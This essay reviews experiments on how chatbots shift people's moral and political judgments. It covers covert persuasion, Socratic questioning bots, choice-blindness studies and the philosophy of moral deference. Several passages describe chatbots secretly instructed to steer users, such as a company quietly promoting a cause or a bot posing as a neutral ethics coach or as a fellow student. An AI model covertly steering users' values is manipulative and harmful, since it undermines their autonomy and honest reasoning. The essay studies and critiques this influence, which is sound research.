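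Hackenburg and colleagues began with ten British policy questions. The two closest to moral questions were whether to strip citizenship from minors who join terrorist organisations abroad, and whether to pay for expensive drugs that help only a minority of patients. Abortion and the death penalty were not included. Their later experiments covered hundreds of issues, including religious freedom and refugee resettlement, but the main results pool all the issues together.

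There are some hints that people's factual beliefs about a political question are easier to change than their opinions on it. Models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive, as were models told to use a listening-first approach borrowed from door-to-door canvassing. In the social media pilot, the one-sided chatbot reduced people's belief that scientists agree social media is harmful by 0.19 standard deviations, and about half of that effect remained eight weeks later. The same conversations had no detectable effect on support for banning social media for children under 16. However, the chatbot's instructions did not mention a ban, so this may show only that people changed their views on the point it argued.

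Views on issues tied to identity may also be harder to shift. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that six-minute chats moved Americans' support for presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100, less than half the typical shift on British policies. In the study by Crabtree and colleagues, conversations about transgender rights had modest effects that shrank within a week. A single study of both moral and non-moral issues would give better evidence than comparing separate studies. Lyu and colleagues asked about abortion and the death penalty, but their chatbots had argued about dilemmas, not those policies.

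### Slow drift and the advice people ask for

The basic income experiment is reassuring about the case where a company quietly tells its chatbot to promote a cause that users haven't asked about. This is one version of a fear many people have, that everyday use of chatbots will slowly change what they value.

Even there, much depends on whether small shifts add up. If the shifts didn't fade, 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks would add up to about 0.22 in a year. But if only a third of each shift remained after the next eight weeks, as in the social media pilot, the total would level off at about 0.05. The second figure seems more realistic, though the estimates behind it are shaky and repeated conversations might make a view last longer than a single one does.

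Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not led to visible persuasion in the real world. However, a one-point shift would be very hard to see without a control group, and Velez and colleagues point out that it could still matter in a close election.

The covert chatbot struggled to persuade people mainly because its subject rarely came up and got only a sentence or two when it did. This limit doesn't apply when people ask for advice. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague or forgive a brother has already raised the subject and wants an answer to that question. If the chatbot leans towards loyalty or strict honesty, that leaning can shape the whole reply. The user's exposure to it is then similar to that in the open conversation that moved people by 21 points, but the user doesn't know about the leaning, as in the covert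 conversation.

People ask for political advice much less often than for personal guidance. An Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite found that users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, while Anthropic's earlier study found that users asked for personal guidance in about 6% of conversations. A slow change in values, if there is one, seems more likely to start with personal guidance.

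The covert chatbot also always argued against what people already thought, whereas a real adviser often agrees with them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but models instructed to strengthen those views did not detectably do so. That makes it less likely that agreement strengthens opinions in a single conversation, though months of agreement about someone's own quarrels could have a different effect.

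Researchers have begun to study repeated conversations in which exposure is guaranteed. In *Talk2AI* (2026), participants discussed the same assigned topic with a language model over four weeks, but the topics were climate change, maths anxiety and health misinformation. To test the fear about values directly, researchers would have to vary the moral leaning of a chatbot that people already consult about their own lives, then ask those people months later about cases they had never discussed with it.

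## Chatbots that ask questions instead of giving verdicts

Most of the chatbots in these experiments recommended an answer or argued for one. Before ChatGPT existed, some philosophers proposed that a machine that helps people with moral problems should mostly ask questions, so that users work out the answer themselves. The experiments that come closest to testing this idea have had mixed results.

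### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, describe a voice assistant that questions its user about a moral problem. The user proposes a solution, and the assistant asks why, whether that is their last reason, what they mean by a particular word, or whether they realise that two of their claims contradict each other. The user makes the final decision. Lara and Deckers model the assistant on Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues compares himself to a midwife helping other people give birth to their own ideas.

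The assistant would check the facts behind a judgment, point out words with several meanings, such as "death" or "person", and show where an argument breaks a rule of logic. It would explain what the main ethical theories imply and mention when the user's view is far from common opinion. It would use sensors to detect hunger or lack of sleep and warn the user that it was a bad time to decide. It would also suggest how to carry out a decision once the user had made it.

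Other philosophers had proposed an adviser that asks users to rank their values and then recommends whatever fits the ranking. Users can reject the recommendation, but Lara and Deckers object that users don't need to understand how it follows from their values and have little reason to question those values. If the adviser stopped working, users might decide no better than before. The Socratic assistant is supposed to leave people better at moral reasoning, so the natural test is how well they reason without it.

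### Can questions be neutral?

Questions can also steer people. One of Lara and Deckers' sample questions is "Do you know that this is not a common value?", which puts more pressure on people with unusual views than on those with popular ones. Early opponents of slavery would have heard this question often, and Lara and Deckers mention slavery when they argue that moral progress depends on dissent.

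In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) responds to the worry that the designer's values will shape the conversation. The assistant, now called SocrAI, would enforce only standards of good reasoning, such as consistency, clear concepts and factual support, and present the widest possible range of views that meet them. Users could interrupt to ask where its information came from.

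This answer works better for logic than for the choice of topics. Whether two claims contradict each other doesn't depend on the designer's beliefs, but logic doesn't determine whether to ask about the victim or the culprit first. Lara also wants the assistant to use virtual reality to show users how other people think and feel. Someone still has to decide whose experience to show, and that choice is much of what people disagree about in disputes over abortion or eating meat.

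Another objection is that an assistant without moral values of its own could only make people better at arguing for whatever they like. Lara replies that many widely held moral positions would fail the tests of consistency and factual support. Several incompatible positions would probably pass, which he accepts because he thinks people should choose their own values.

People may also know what is right and still not do it. Lara and Deckers answer that good arguments can change what people want, especially when people feel they reached the conclusion themselves. They expect the assistant to influence people more than human advisers do, partly because people trust machines. But if the assistant's questions favoured one side, that trust and sense of ownership would make the bias more effective and harder to notice.

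Teng and colleagues instructed a chatbot, which posed as a neutral ethics coach, to present moral considerations "through questions and comparisons". It was told to make some judgments stricter by bringing up irreversible harm or alternatives the wrongdoer had neglected, and others more lenient by bringing up the pressure the wrongdoer was under or ways to repair the damage. Ratings moved in both directions, yet participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that chatted about neutral topics.

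Each of those considerations is reasonable to raise, so checking the questions one at a time would not have revealed the bias, which came from what the chatbot emphasised and left out. The chatbot also offered principles and comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how much effect the questions had by themselves. Teng and colleagues instructed the chatbot that the user's final rating should be "more justified and more reflective", but they measured only the ratings, not the reasons behind them.

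Their supplementary analysis also suggests that the lasting shift towards leniency was smaller than it looked. Participants' ratings of events they had rated above five but not discussed also fell over the following two weeks, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. Some of the drop that remained for the discussed events would therefore probably have happened without the discussion.

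Users may dislike being questioned. Lara admits that questioning can be unpleasant and that the assistant will appeal mainly to people who already value examining their lives. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared a Socratic chatbot for teachers with one that gave long answers. The teachers wrote more to the Socratic chatbot, and some saw it as a partner in thinking through problems. Others found it frustrating, including a new teacher who said, "I just want it to give me the solution".

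### The street epistemologist

Street epistemologists ask people how they came to hold a belief and how reliable that way of forming beliefs is, and try not to debate the belief. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot version, called Chip, on believers in conspiracy theories. Chip ran on GPT-4 and was instructed to ask one question at a time. It asked why the belief mattered to the person, where it had come from, what doubts they had, and how they would react to evidence against it. Unlike the chatbots that rebutted conspiracy theories with evidence, Chip was not supposed to state any facts.

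Meyer and colleagues surveyed 2,036 US adults in April 2024. Three-quarters rated their agreement with seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. Those who rated at least one theory 6 or higher continued with one that they had rated that high. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to Chip for about five minutes, to list their reservations about the theory, or to list their reasons for believing it. The remaining quarter rated statements about food, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and those who agreed with one listed their reservations about it. Everyone then rated their theory or food statement again.

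Agreement fell significantly in all four groups, and no two groups differed significantly. In the regression analysis of 1,236 people, agreement fell 0.03 points more after talking to Chip than after listing reasons, but 0.24 points less after talking to Chip than after listing reservations. The margin of error is about 0.3 points either way, so Chip was at best slightly more effective than asking people to write down their own doubts.

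The regression and the make-up of the sample imply a small drop in agreement, about 0.4 points out of 10, after a conversation with Chip. Regression to the mean, rather than Chip, could account for most of this drop, because the researchers had selected people with high ratings and had no comparison group that rated the theory twice without a conversation. Regression to the mean probably also explains why, in the first experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the control group's belief in theories they had endorsed fell by the equivalent of a third of a point on this scale.

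Reflection may weaken beliefs, as Meyer and colleagues conclude, but their experiment can't separate its effect from regression to the mean. Belief didn't drop significantly among people who said accuracy was extremely important to them, or among those most inclined to see conspiracies. The researchers suspect that those who valued accuracy were confident they were right. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, since people with settled views tend to give steadier answers.

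Agreement with the food statements fell about as much, so if reflection did cause the drop, it apparently did so whether or not the belief was a conspiracy theory. The researchers warn that similar questions could weaken true beliefs, at least for a while. This is also a problem for moral advice, because a person who becomes less sure that cruelty is wrong has not necessarily reasoned better than someone who stays sure.

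Chip wasn't entirely neutral either. Its instructions were to guide people towards "potential contradictions" and to end with a summary of where they had shown willingness to reconsider. The instructions didn't include pointing out which of the person's reasons had held up.

Chip also sometimes failed to examine the answers to its questions. One participant believed that the US Food and Drug Administration was hiding natural cures. When Chip asked for evidence, the participant complained that New York and other cities were unsafe. Chip acknowledged the concern and moved on to its next question. A good human questioner would have asked what crime had to do with medicine, and a newer model might have too.

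Meyer and colleagues measured agreement only once after the task, immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the drop lasted.

### Did people give better reasons?

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), which presents a Socratic chatbot for students writing essays, cites an experiment in which people received AI feedback on statements, some of them logically flawed. They identified the flawed statements more accurately when the feedback was given as questions rather than explanations. This supports part of Lara and Deckers' proposal, but moral dilemmas, unlike logical flaws, often have no correct answer that researchers can check.

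Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, studied the reasons people gave in a moral discussion. In groups of three, university students spent ten minutes discussing whether a driverless car should be programmed to swerve, sacrificing its passenger to save ten pedestrians, stay on course to protect the passenger, or choose at random. In two-thirds of the groups, the third member was secretly GPT-5, which either was supportive and sought consensus or was contrarian, questioning ideas and suggesting alternatives. Of the 217 students, 124 were in groups with an AI, and most of them didn't realise it.

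| Group | Students' claims with a reason or qualification | Estimated chance of changing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Three students | 76% | 17% |
| Two students and a supportive AI | 86% | 21% |
| Two students and a contrarian AI | 77% | 30% |

Only the supportive AI significantly raised the share of claims that came with a reason or a qualification. The increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18 percentage points. The contrarian AI, which was closer to a Socratic questioner, made no detectable difference. This doesn't refute the Socratic proposal, because the AI posed as another student and also introduced its own views.

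The differences in how often students changed their decision could easily be due to chance. The students' starting positions mattered more, and those who had first chosen to swerve were the least likely to change. Jin and colleagues analysed whether students changed their minds, but not whether either AI steered them towards a particular option.

After the discussion, the students explained their decisions alone. Jin and colleagues scored how many kinds of moral concern each explanation drew on and how well it connected them. Neither AI detectably changed these scores. The supportive AI may have encouraged students to give reasons during the discussion without making them better at it. But the two measures differ, since a student can give a reason for every claim while thinking about only one kind of concern. The researchers did not retest the students later.

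*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the influence of language models with that of deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss policies together and then give their opinions. In 4,088 conversations with language models, participants' views on individual policies changed by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on one set of questions and 1.30 on another. These averages count movement in either direction, so opinion as a whole may have shifted less.

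The comparison could help detect steering. If a chatbot's users consistently moved in a direction that people in the polls did not, its designers would have reason to look for bias in its questions. A match would be less informative, because the organisers of a deliberative poll also choose what information participants receive, and two groups can reach the same opinions for reasons of very different quality.

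### One dilemma, two conversations

Suppose Maya discovers that her colleague Daniel has been adding hours to his timesheets. The client pays by the hour, and Daniel is looking after his sick father. She asks a chatbot whether to report him.

In one version, the chatbot says Maya should report Daniel, because the client is paying for work that nobody did, and suggests warning him first. Maya agrees. In the other version, the chatbot asks Maya what she is leaning towards. She says she would keep quiet because Daniel is having a terrible year. The chatbot asks who is paying for the extra hours, and whether she would keep quiet for someone she disliked. She admits that she wouldn't. It then asks whether she could do anything short of reporting him. She decides to give Daniel until Friday to correct the timesheets, and to report him if he doesn't.

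Maya does almost the same thing in both versions, so we can't tell from her verdict which conversation improved her reasoning. The second looks better because she found a flaw in her own argument, but she may also have guessed which answer the chatbot's questions were leading toward. If the chatbot had asked how Daniel's losing his job would affect his father, she might have kept quiet and felt just as sure that she had worked it out herself.

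An experimenter could give people like Maya new cases to judge without the chatbot, and vary two details. The first is whether the client pays by the hour or a fixed price, which should affect the judgment because false hours cost a fixed-price client nothing. The second is whether the person judging the case likes the colleague, which should not affect it. The table shows an invented result.

| Share who would report the colleague | Verdict first | Questions first |
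|---|---|---|
| Client overcharged, colleague liked | 60% | 75% |
| Client overcharged, colleague disliked | 80% | 85% |
| Client not overcharged, colleague liked | 40% | 35% |
| Client not overcharged, colleague disliked | 60% | 45% |

The verdict-first and questions-first groups would both report the colleague 60% of the time on average, so comparing only the averages would show no difference. But in the verdict-first group, overcharging the client raises reporting by 20 percentage points, and so does disliking the colleague. In the questions-first group, overcharging raises it by 40 points and dislike by only 10, so people in this group respond more to the harm to the client and are swayed less by their personal feelings, which shouldn't matter. The test works only if people with different moral views can agree beforehand which details should count.

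The experimenter should also ask participants to explain their judgments and give the best objection to them. Raters who don't know which chatbot a participant used could then score the answers, giving credit for good reasons on either side. This matters because people can change their verdicts without being given reasons. Krügel and colleagues found that advice with no argument was about as influential as advice with one.

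Two more groups would help explain any improvement. One would read the points raised by the questions as plain statements, to test whether the question form matters. The other would write down its own doubts without a chatbot, an exercise that worked at least about as well as Chip in the experiment on conspiracy beliefs. To check for steering, the experimenter could randomly give half of the questions-first group questions about the client and the other half questions about Daniel's father. If the two halves reached different verdicts, the choice of questions would be responsible. All the groups would then need to judge new cases some weeks later, because the Socratic assistant is meant to improve how people reason without it.

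## What a lasting shift shows about moral reflection

People may still hold a new moral judgment weeks after talking to a chatbot because they thought about the chatbot's reasons and accepted them, because they trust the chatbot, or because they remember giving that judgment. A lasting shift alone therefore doesn't show that they reflected on the reasons. When researchers secretly reversed people's survey answers, some of the resulting changes of opinion lasted a week, although nobody had argued for them.

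### Four explanations of the same shift

Suppose Nadia reads a chatbot's argument for pushing the man off the footbridge, says that pushing him is right, and says so again two weeks later. She may have found the argument convincing. She may have deferred to the chatbot, adopting its verdict without relying on its reasons. She may have wanted to please the researchers, who had presumably shown her the advice to see whether it worked. Or she may assume that her first answer is what she thinks, simply because she gave it.

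The table shows what each explanation predicts in three tests.

| Explanation | Advice without reasons | Same question weeks later | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by reasons | Little shift, unless people already know the reasons | Shift lasts while they accept the reasons | Shift wherever the same reasons apply |
| Deference | Shift if they trust the adviser | Shift lasts while they remember the verdict and trust the adviser | Little shift without new advice |
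| Wish to please the researcher | Shift if they can guess the desired answer | Shift shrinks as the pressure fades | Shift only if they can guess the desired answer |
| Loyalty to a recorded answer | Shift if the advice affects the answer they record | Shift lasts while they remember that answer | Little shift, except in very similar cases |

In the footbridge dilemma, advice without reasons shifted judgments about as much as advice with reasons. Persuasion could explain this only if participants already knew the arguments. Shifts that lasted two weeks are hard to explain by a wish to please, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test participants on new cases after that delay.

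Even a shift on new cases might come from deference. If Nadia accepted the rule "save the most lives" on the chatbot's authority, she could apply it to new dilemmas without understanding the reasons for it. To test this, researchers could tell participants afterwards that a coin toss had decided which side the chatbot argued for. That would give people who had deferred a reason to drop the verdict, but not people who had found the argument convincing, since the coin toss doesn't weaken the argument. Some participants might keep the verdict only to stay consistent with the answer they had recorded, so the researchers would also need a group that had not yet recorded one.

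More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Nadia might defer to the model at first and find good reasons for its verdict a week later.

### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Psychologists disagree about how often reasons cause moral judgments. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) begins with a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, keep it a secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say at once that this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, until they remember the contraception. They say the siblings will be hurt, though the story makes clear that they were not. Many eventually say that they can't explain it but just know it's wrong, a reaction known as moral dumbfounding.

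In Haidt's social intuitionist model, a moral judgment usually starts with an intuition, a sudden feeling that something is right or wrong. Reasoning comes afterwards, when the person looks for arguments to support the judgment they have already made. People can also reason their way to a different judgment in private, or imagine themselves in someone else's position and have a new intuition, but Haidt thinks both are rare.

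Other people have more influence in this model. Their arguments can change someone's judgment, mainly by triggering a new intuition rather than by logic. Knowing what friends or acquaintances have concluded can also change it, even if they give no reasons. So the model allows for both of the main findings about chatbots, that their arguments can change people's judgments and that their verdicts alone can too. But Haidt was writing about people with social ties, and it is not obvious why anyone would want to agree with a chatbot they have just started using.

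Haidt expects two people to converge if at least one starts without a strong intuition, and arguments to have little effect if both have strong opposing ones. The Japanese counterargument experiment fits this prediction, because participants who found a dilemma hard were more likely to reverse their judgment. The American trolley experiment fits less well, since the advice had a larger effect on the footbridge case even though pushing a man off a bridge is supposed to provoke a stronger feeling than pulling a switch.

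The model may also explain why correcting a factual belief can leave a moral judgment unchanged. People who believe that life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, but Haidt argues that they may make the judgment first and adopt the belief afterwards to justify it.

Haidt is describing how people make moral judgments, not recommending that they trust their intuitions, and he cites evidence that trusting them can lead to disastrous public policy.

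### Can a good argument change a moral judgment?

Defenders of moral reasoning reply that people do deliberate about right and wrong and sometimes change their minds as a result. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) argue that moral judgment involves both emotional responses and conscious reasoning, citing evidence from brain imaging and reaction times.

Critics also question what dumbfounding shows. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark may doubt that the siblings were unharmed, and that doubt is a reason even if the interviewer doesn't accept it. *Reasons or Rationalisations* tested whether people judge by such reasons. Few participants consistently stated, endorsed and applied a principle about harm, and the study still found evidence of dumbfounding. This makes harm a less convincing explanation for their condemnation, but people who are inconsistent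 about a principle may still have a reason.

In the best-known experimental reply to Haidt, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) gave people a story like his, about consensual incest between adult siblings, along with a strong or a weak argument that the incest was acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive when people had time to think about it. We would expect this if people were examining the arguments, since someone who merely wants to agree has no need to tell a strong argument from a weak one.

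That result has not replicated well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two attempts to reproduce it with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to consider the argument. Among the first 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made a difference. Among another 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, but extra time did not increase it. Paxton and colleagues had also found that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after solving puzzles designed to make them reflect. FORRT's online replication record, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists a later attempt in which the puzzles had no such effect.

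The failed replications weaken the case for reflection, but incest is a hard test because most people start with a strong feeling about it. Arguments may have more effect when people are torn. The backlash against absurd reasons in Landes and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that people pay some attention to arguments. However, rejecting a bad argument takes less thought than following a good one to an unwelcome conclusion.

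*Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (Royzman, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) provides more indirect evidence, using a test of cognitive reflection. One of the standard questions asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, though 10 is tempting. People who did better on the test were more selective about which violations they treated as moral wrongs, as opposed to breaches of convention. They may have reasoned their way to this view, but the study compared different people and did not change how much anyone reflected.

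Reflection also doesn't always make people's judgments more utilitarian. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes research in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences (*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*). So if a chatbot makes someone more utilitarian, we can't infer that they have reflected more.

### Defending an answer they never gave

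If people can invent reasons for a judgment, their explanations are weak evidence of how they reached it. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden have tested this with a method called choice blindness, in which they secretly change a person's choice and see whether the person notices.

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles. The rest rated current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

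The researchers had attached some of the statements to the first page on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

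Participants failed to correct just over half of the reversed answers, and 69% of participants missed at least one. They missed 31% of the reversals even when the original answer was at one end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals.

Many participants also argued for the reversed position. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the participants' original answers. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that at least one explanation supported the opposite of the original view.

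It is hard to attribute this to a wish to please the experimenter, who argued for neither side. Participants could also easily correct the answer, because anyone can misread a statement or tick the wrong end of a scale. Some may have been embarrassed to admit a mistake, but the researchers also counted a reversal as noticed if the person said afterwards that something had seemed wrong.

The result supports Haidt's claim that people can produce reasons after the fact. But Hall and colleagues point out that it is also a problem for his model. If strong intuitions drive moral judgments, the reversed statement should have felt wrong, and more people should have noticed. They suggest that argument may therefore have a larger role in moral judgment than it has in theories based on feeling.

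### A week after the false feedback

The park experiment could not show whether anyone's opinion had changed for long, because the researchers revealed the trick at the end. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 140 people and then repeated the experiment with 232.

Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as whether the state should take over responsibility for schools from local councils. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read out each answer and confirm it, while the rest also had to explain it. Everyone rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and after about a week. Participants did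 not learn about the altered answers until the end.

As in the park, participants accepted about half of the altered answers. The table shows how many of their later ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from their original answers.

| What happened to the original answer | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, one week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, one week later |
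|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, but the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The first row exaggerates the average effect because participants tended to accept alterations on issues they had been less sure about. Comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones avoids this problem, because the tablet randomly selected which answers to alter. With that comparison, the published estimates imply a shift of about 12 or 13 points out of 100 after a few minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

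These effects are modest, but they lasted a week without any argument from another person. Strandberg and colleagues explain them by self-perception, the idea that people partly work out what they think from what they have said, much as they would work out someone else's opinion. This can be rational, because a record of your own answer is evidence of your opinion if you have no reason to doubt the record.

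Strandberg and colleagues also conclude that explaining the false answer made the shift larger. Among the answers that people accepted, the shift after a week was about 10 points for those who only confirmed the answer and 20 for those who also explained it, according to the combined estimates. But people who had to explain their answers corrected more of the alterations, by about ten percentage points, so the ones they still accepted may have been on issues where their opinion was easier to change. Across all altered answers, explaining increased the immediate shift by only about three points, a difference that was not significant in either experiment. People who talked longer about an answer they had accepted also did not change their opinion more.

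If explaining their views strengthens a change in people's judgment, chatbots that ask for explanations might make people more attached to whatever view they are defending.

Choice blindness doesn't always lead to a lasting change. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) swapped the faces people had chosen for different ones and found that people liked the substituted faces more immediately afterwards. According to Strandberg and colleagues, this effect had disappeared a week later. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found that altering people's survey answers did not change how they intended to vote. Participants were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change, so some trace of their original opinion must have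 remained.

In most of the chatbot experiments, people recorded a judgment soon after the advice, which gave them an answer they could later stick to. The Swedish results show that someone can keep a new opinion for a week, and give fluent reasons for it, without having reached it by reflection. They don't show that sticking to an earlier answer caused the chatbot shifts, and a week is shorter than the two weeks or two months in the chatbot studies.

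### Is it wrong to take a moral verdict on trust?

Philosophers disagree about whether deferring to someone else's moral judgment is worse than reflecting for yourself. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) asks whether you may believe that eating meat is wrong just because a friend says so. Few people object to trusting the friend on the factual question of whether animals can suffer, but many feel that you should make up your own mind about whether it is wrong to eat them.

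Hills's explanation is that a person who takes the verdict on trust may know that it is true but lacks moral understanding. She defines understanding as a set of abilities: following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving an explanation in your own words, working out from the reasons that the act is wrong, and doing the same in similar but not identical cases. A friend can tell you a verdict in one sentence, but you have to develop these abilities through practice.

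Understanding also affects how much credit a person deserves. Immanuel Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who gives it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. His action is right and he may mean well, but he doesn't act for the reasons that make the action right, so in her view it lacks moral worth.

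Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people rely on moral advice all the time, often for good reasons. In one of her examples, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl at school. Susan can't tell whether this is teasing or bullying, and she knows she tends to make excuses for her friends. Thinking harder may not help, because the same bias can affect that too. She may do better to trust someone who isn't involved. Other people may also be better judges of a particular kind of wrong. For example, a student from a minority group may be better at recognising a racist remark.

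Another defence, *Moral Deference*, starts from the duty to avoid doing wrong. If an expert is less likely than you to make a moral mistake, deferring to them lowers your risk of wronging someone, so it can be admirable or even required. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that trusting testimony gives you knowledge without understanding, but argues that something can be less than ideal without being bad.

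The two sides are closer than they first appear. Hills accepts that people with poor judgment should sometimes do as they are told, and that trusting a reliable adviser could be a first step towards understanding. Sliwa accepts that people often need to consider whether advice is plausible. They still disagree about whether anything is wrong with deference itself. Hills thinks a virtuous person would rarely rely on it, while Sliwa thinks the troubling cases have other causes, such as an adviser who isn't reliable on the question.

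Sliwa's defence of deference does not cover questions on which thoughtful people disagree, because a friend's answer then depends on which friend you happened to ask, and you have no good reason to trust it. She compares this to a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. The footbridge case in the trolley experiments is controversial in this way, so even a defender of deference would not recommend following a chatbot's verdict on it.

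### Good advice and arbitrary advice

Suppose Ruth is writing a job reference for a friend who often missed deadlines. She asks a chatbot whether it is okay to leave this out. It tells her to mention the missed deadlines, because the employer will rely on what she writes. Suppose also that the advice is right and the chatbot is reliable on such questions. Ruth follows the advice, and a month later she still thinks it was right.

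On Sliwa's view, Ruth may have done well even if she never thought about the reason, provided she had grounds to trust the chatbot. Her friendship gave her a motive, which the chatbot didn't have, to leave out the deadlines. Hills would want to know whether Ruth can now judge other cases herself. If a neighbour asks her to recommend a babysitter, she would need to see that the neighbour will rely on her word too. If another employer asks only for the dates of her friend's employment, she would need to see that she doesn't have to mention deadlines. Ruth has the beginnings of moral understanding if she can see these things without asking the chatbot each time. Otherwise she has only its verdicts.

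Now suppose Omar asks another chatbot the same question, but its answer depends on how he words it. It happens to answer that loyalty comes first, so he leaves the deadlines out. He agrees with the advice, can explain it well, and still believes it a month later. But his choice was wrong, so in Hills's terms he can't understand why it was right. Sliwa's defence doesn't help him either, because a slightly different question would have produced the opposite answer, as asking a different friend might have.

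If Omar's wording had happened to produce the same answer as Ruth's, he would have done the right thing by luck, still with no good reason to trust the chatbot. But if the chatbot had also explained that the employer would rely on the letter, he could have examined that reason and learned to apply it elsewhere. Arbitrary advice can therefore lead to understanding, as long as the person comes to rely on a good reason and not on the adviser.

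Ruth and Omar would look much the same in a follow-up survey, since both kept their judgment for a month and can defend it. They may also feel equally sure. Deferring to a more reliable judge requires some way of telling who is reliable. People may not be good at this with chatbots, since Landes and colleagues' chatbot wasn't noticeably less influential when its answers were useless.

Omar could test the advice by starting a new conversation and describing the situation from the employer's side. If the advice changed while the facts stayed the same, he would know not to rely on it. He would then have to decide whether his loyalty to a friend outweighs what he owes an employer who trusts his letter.
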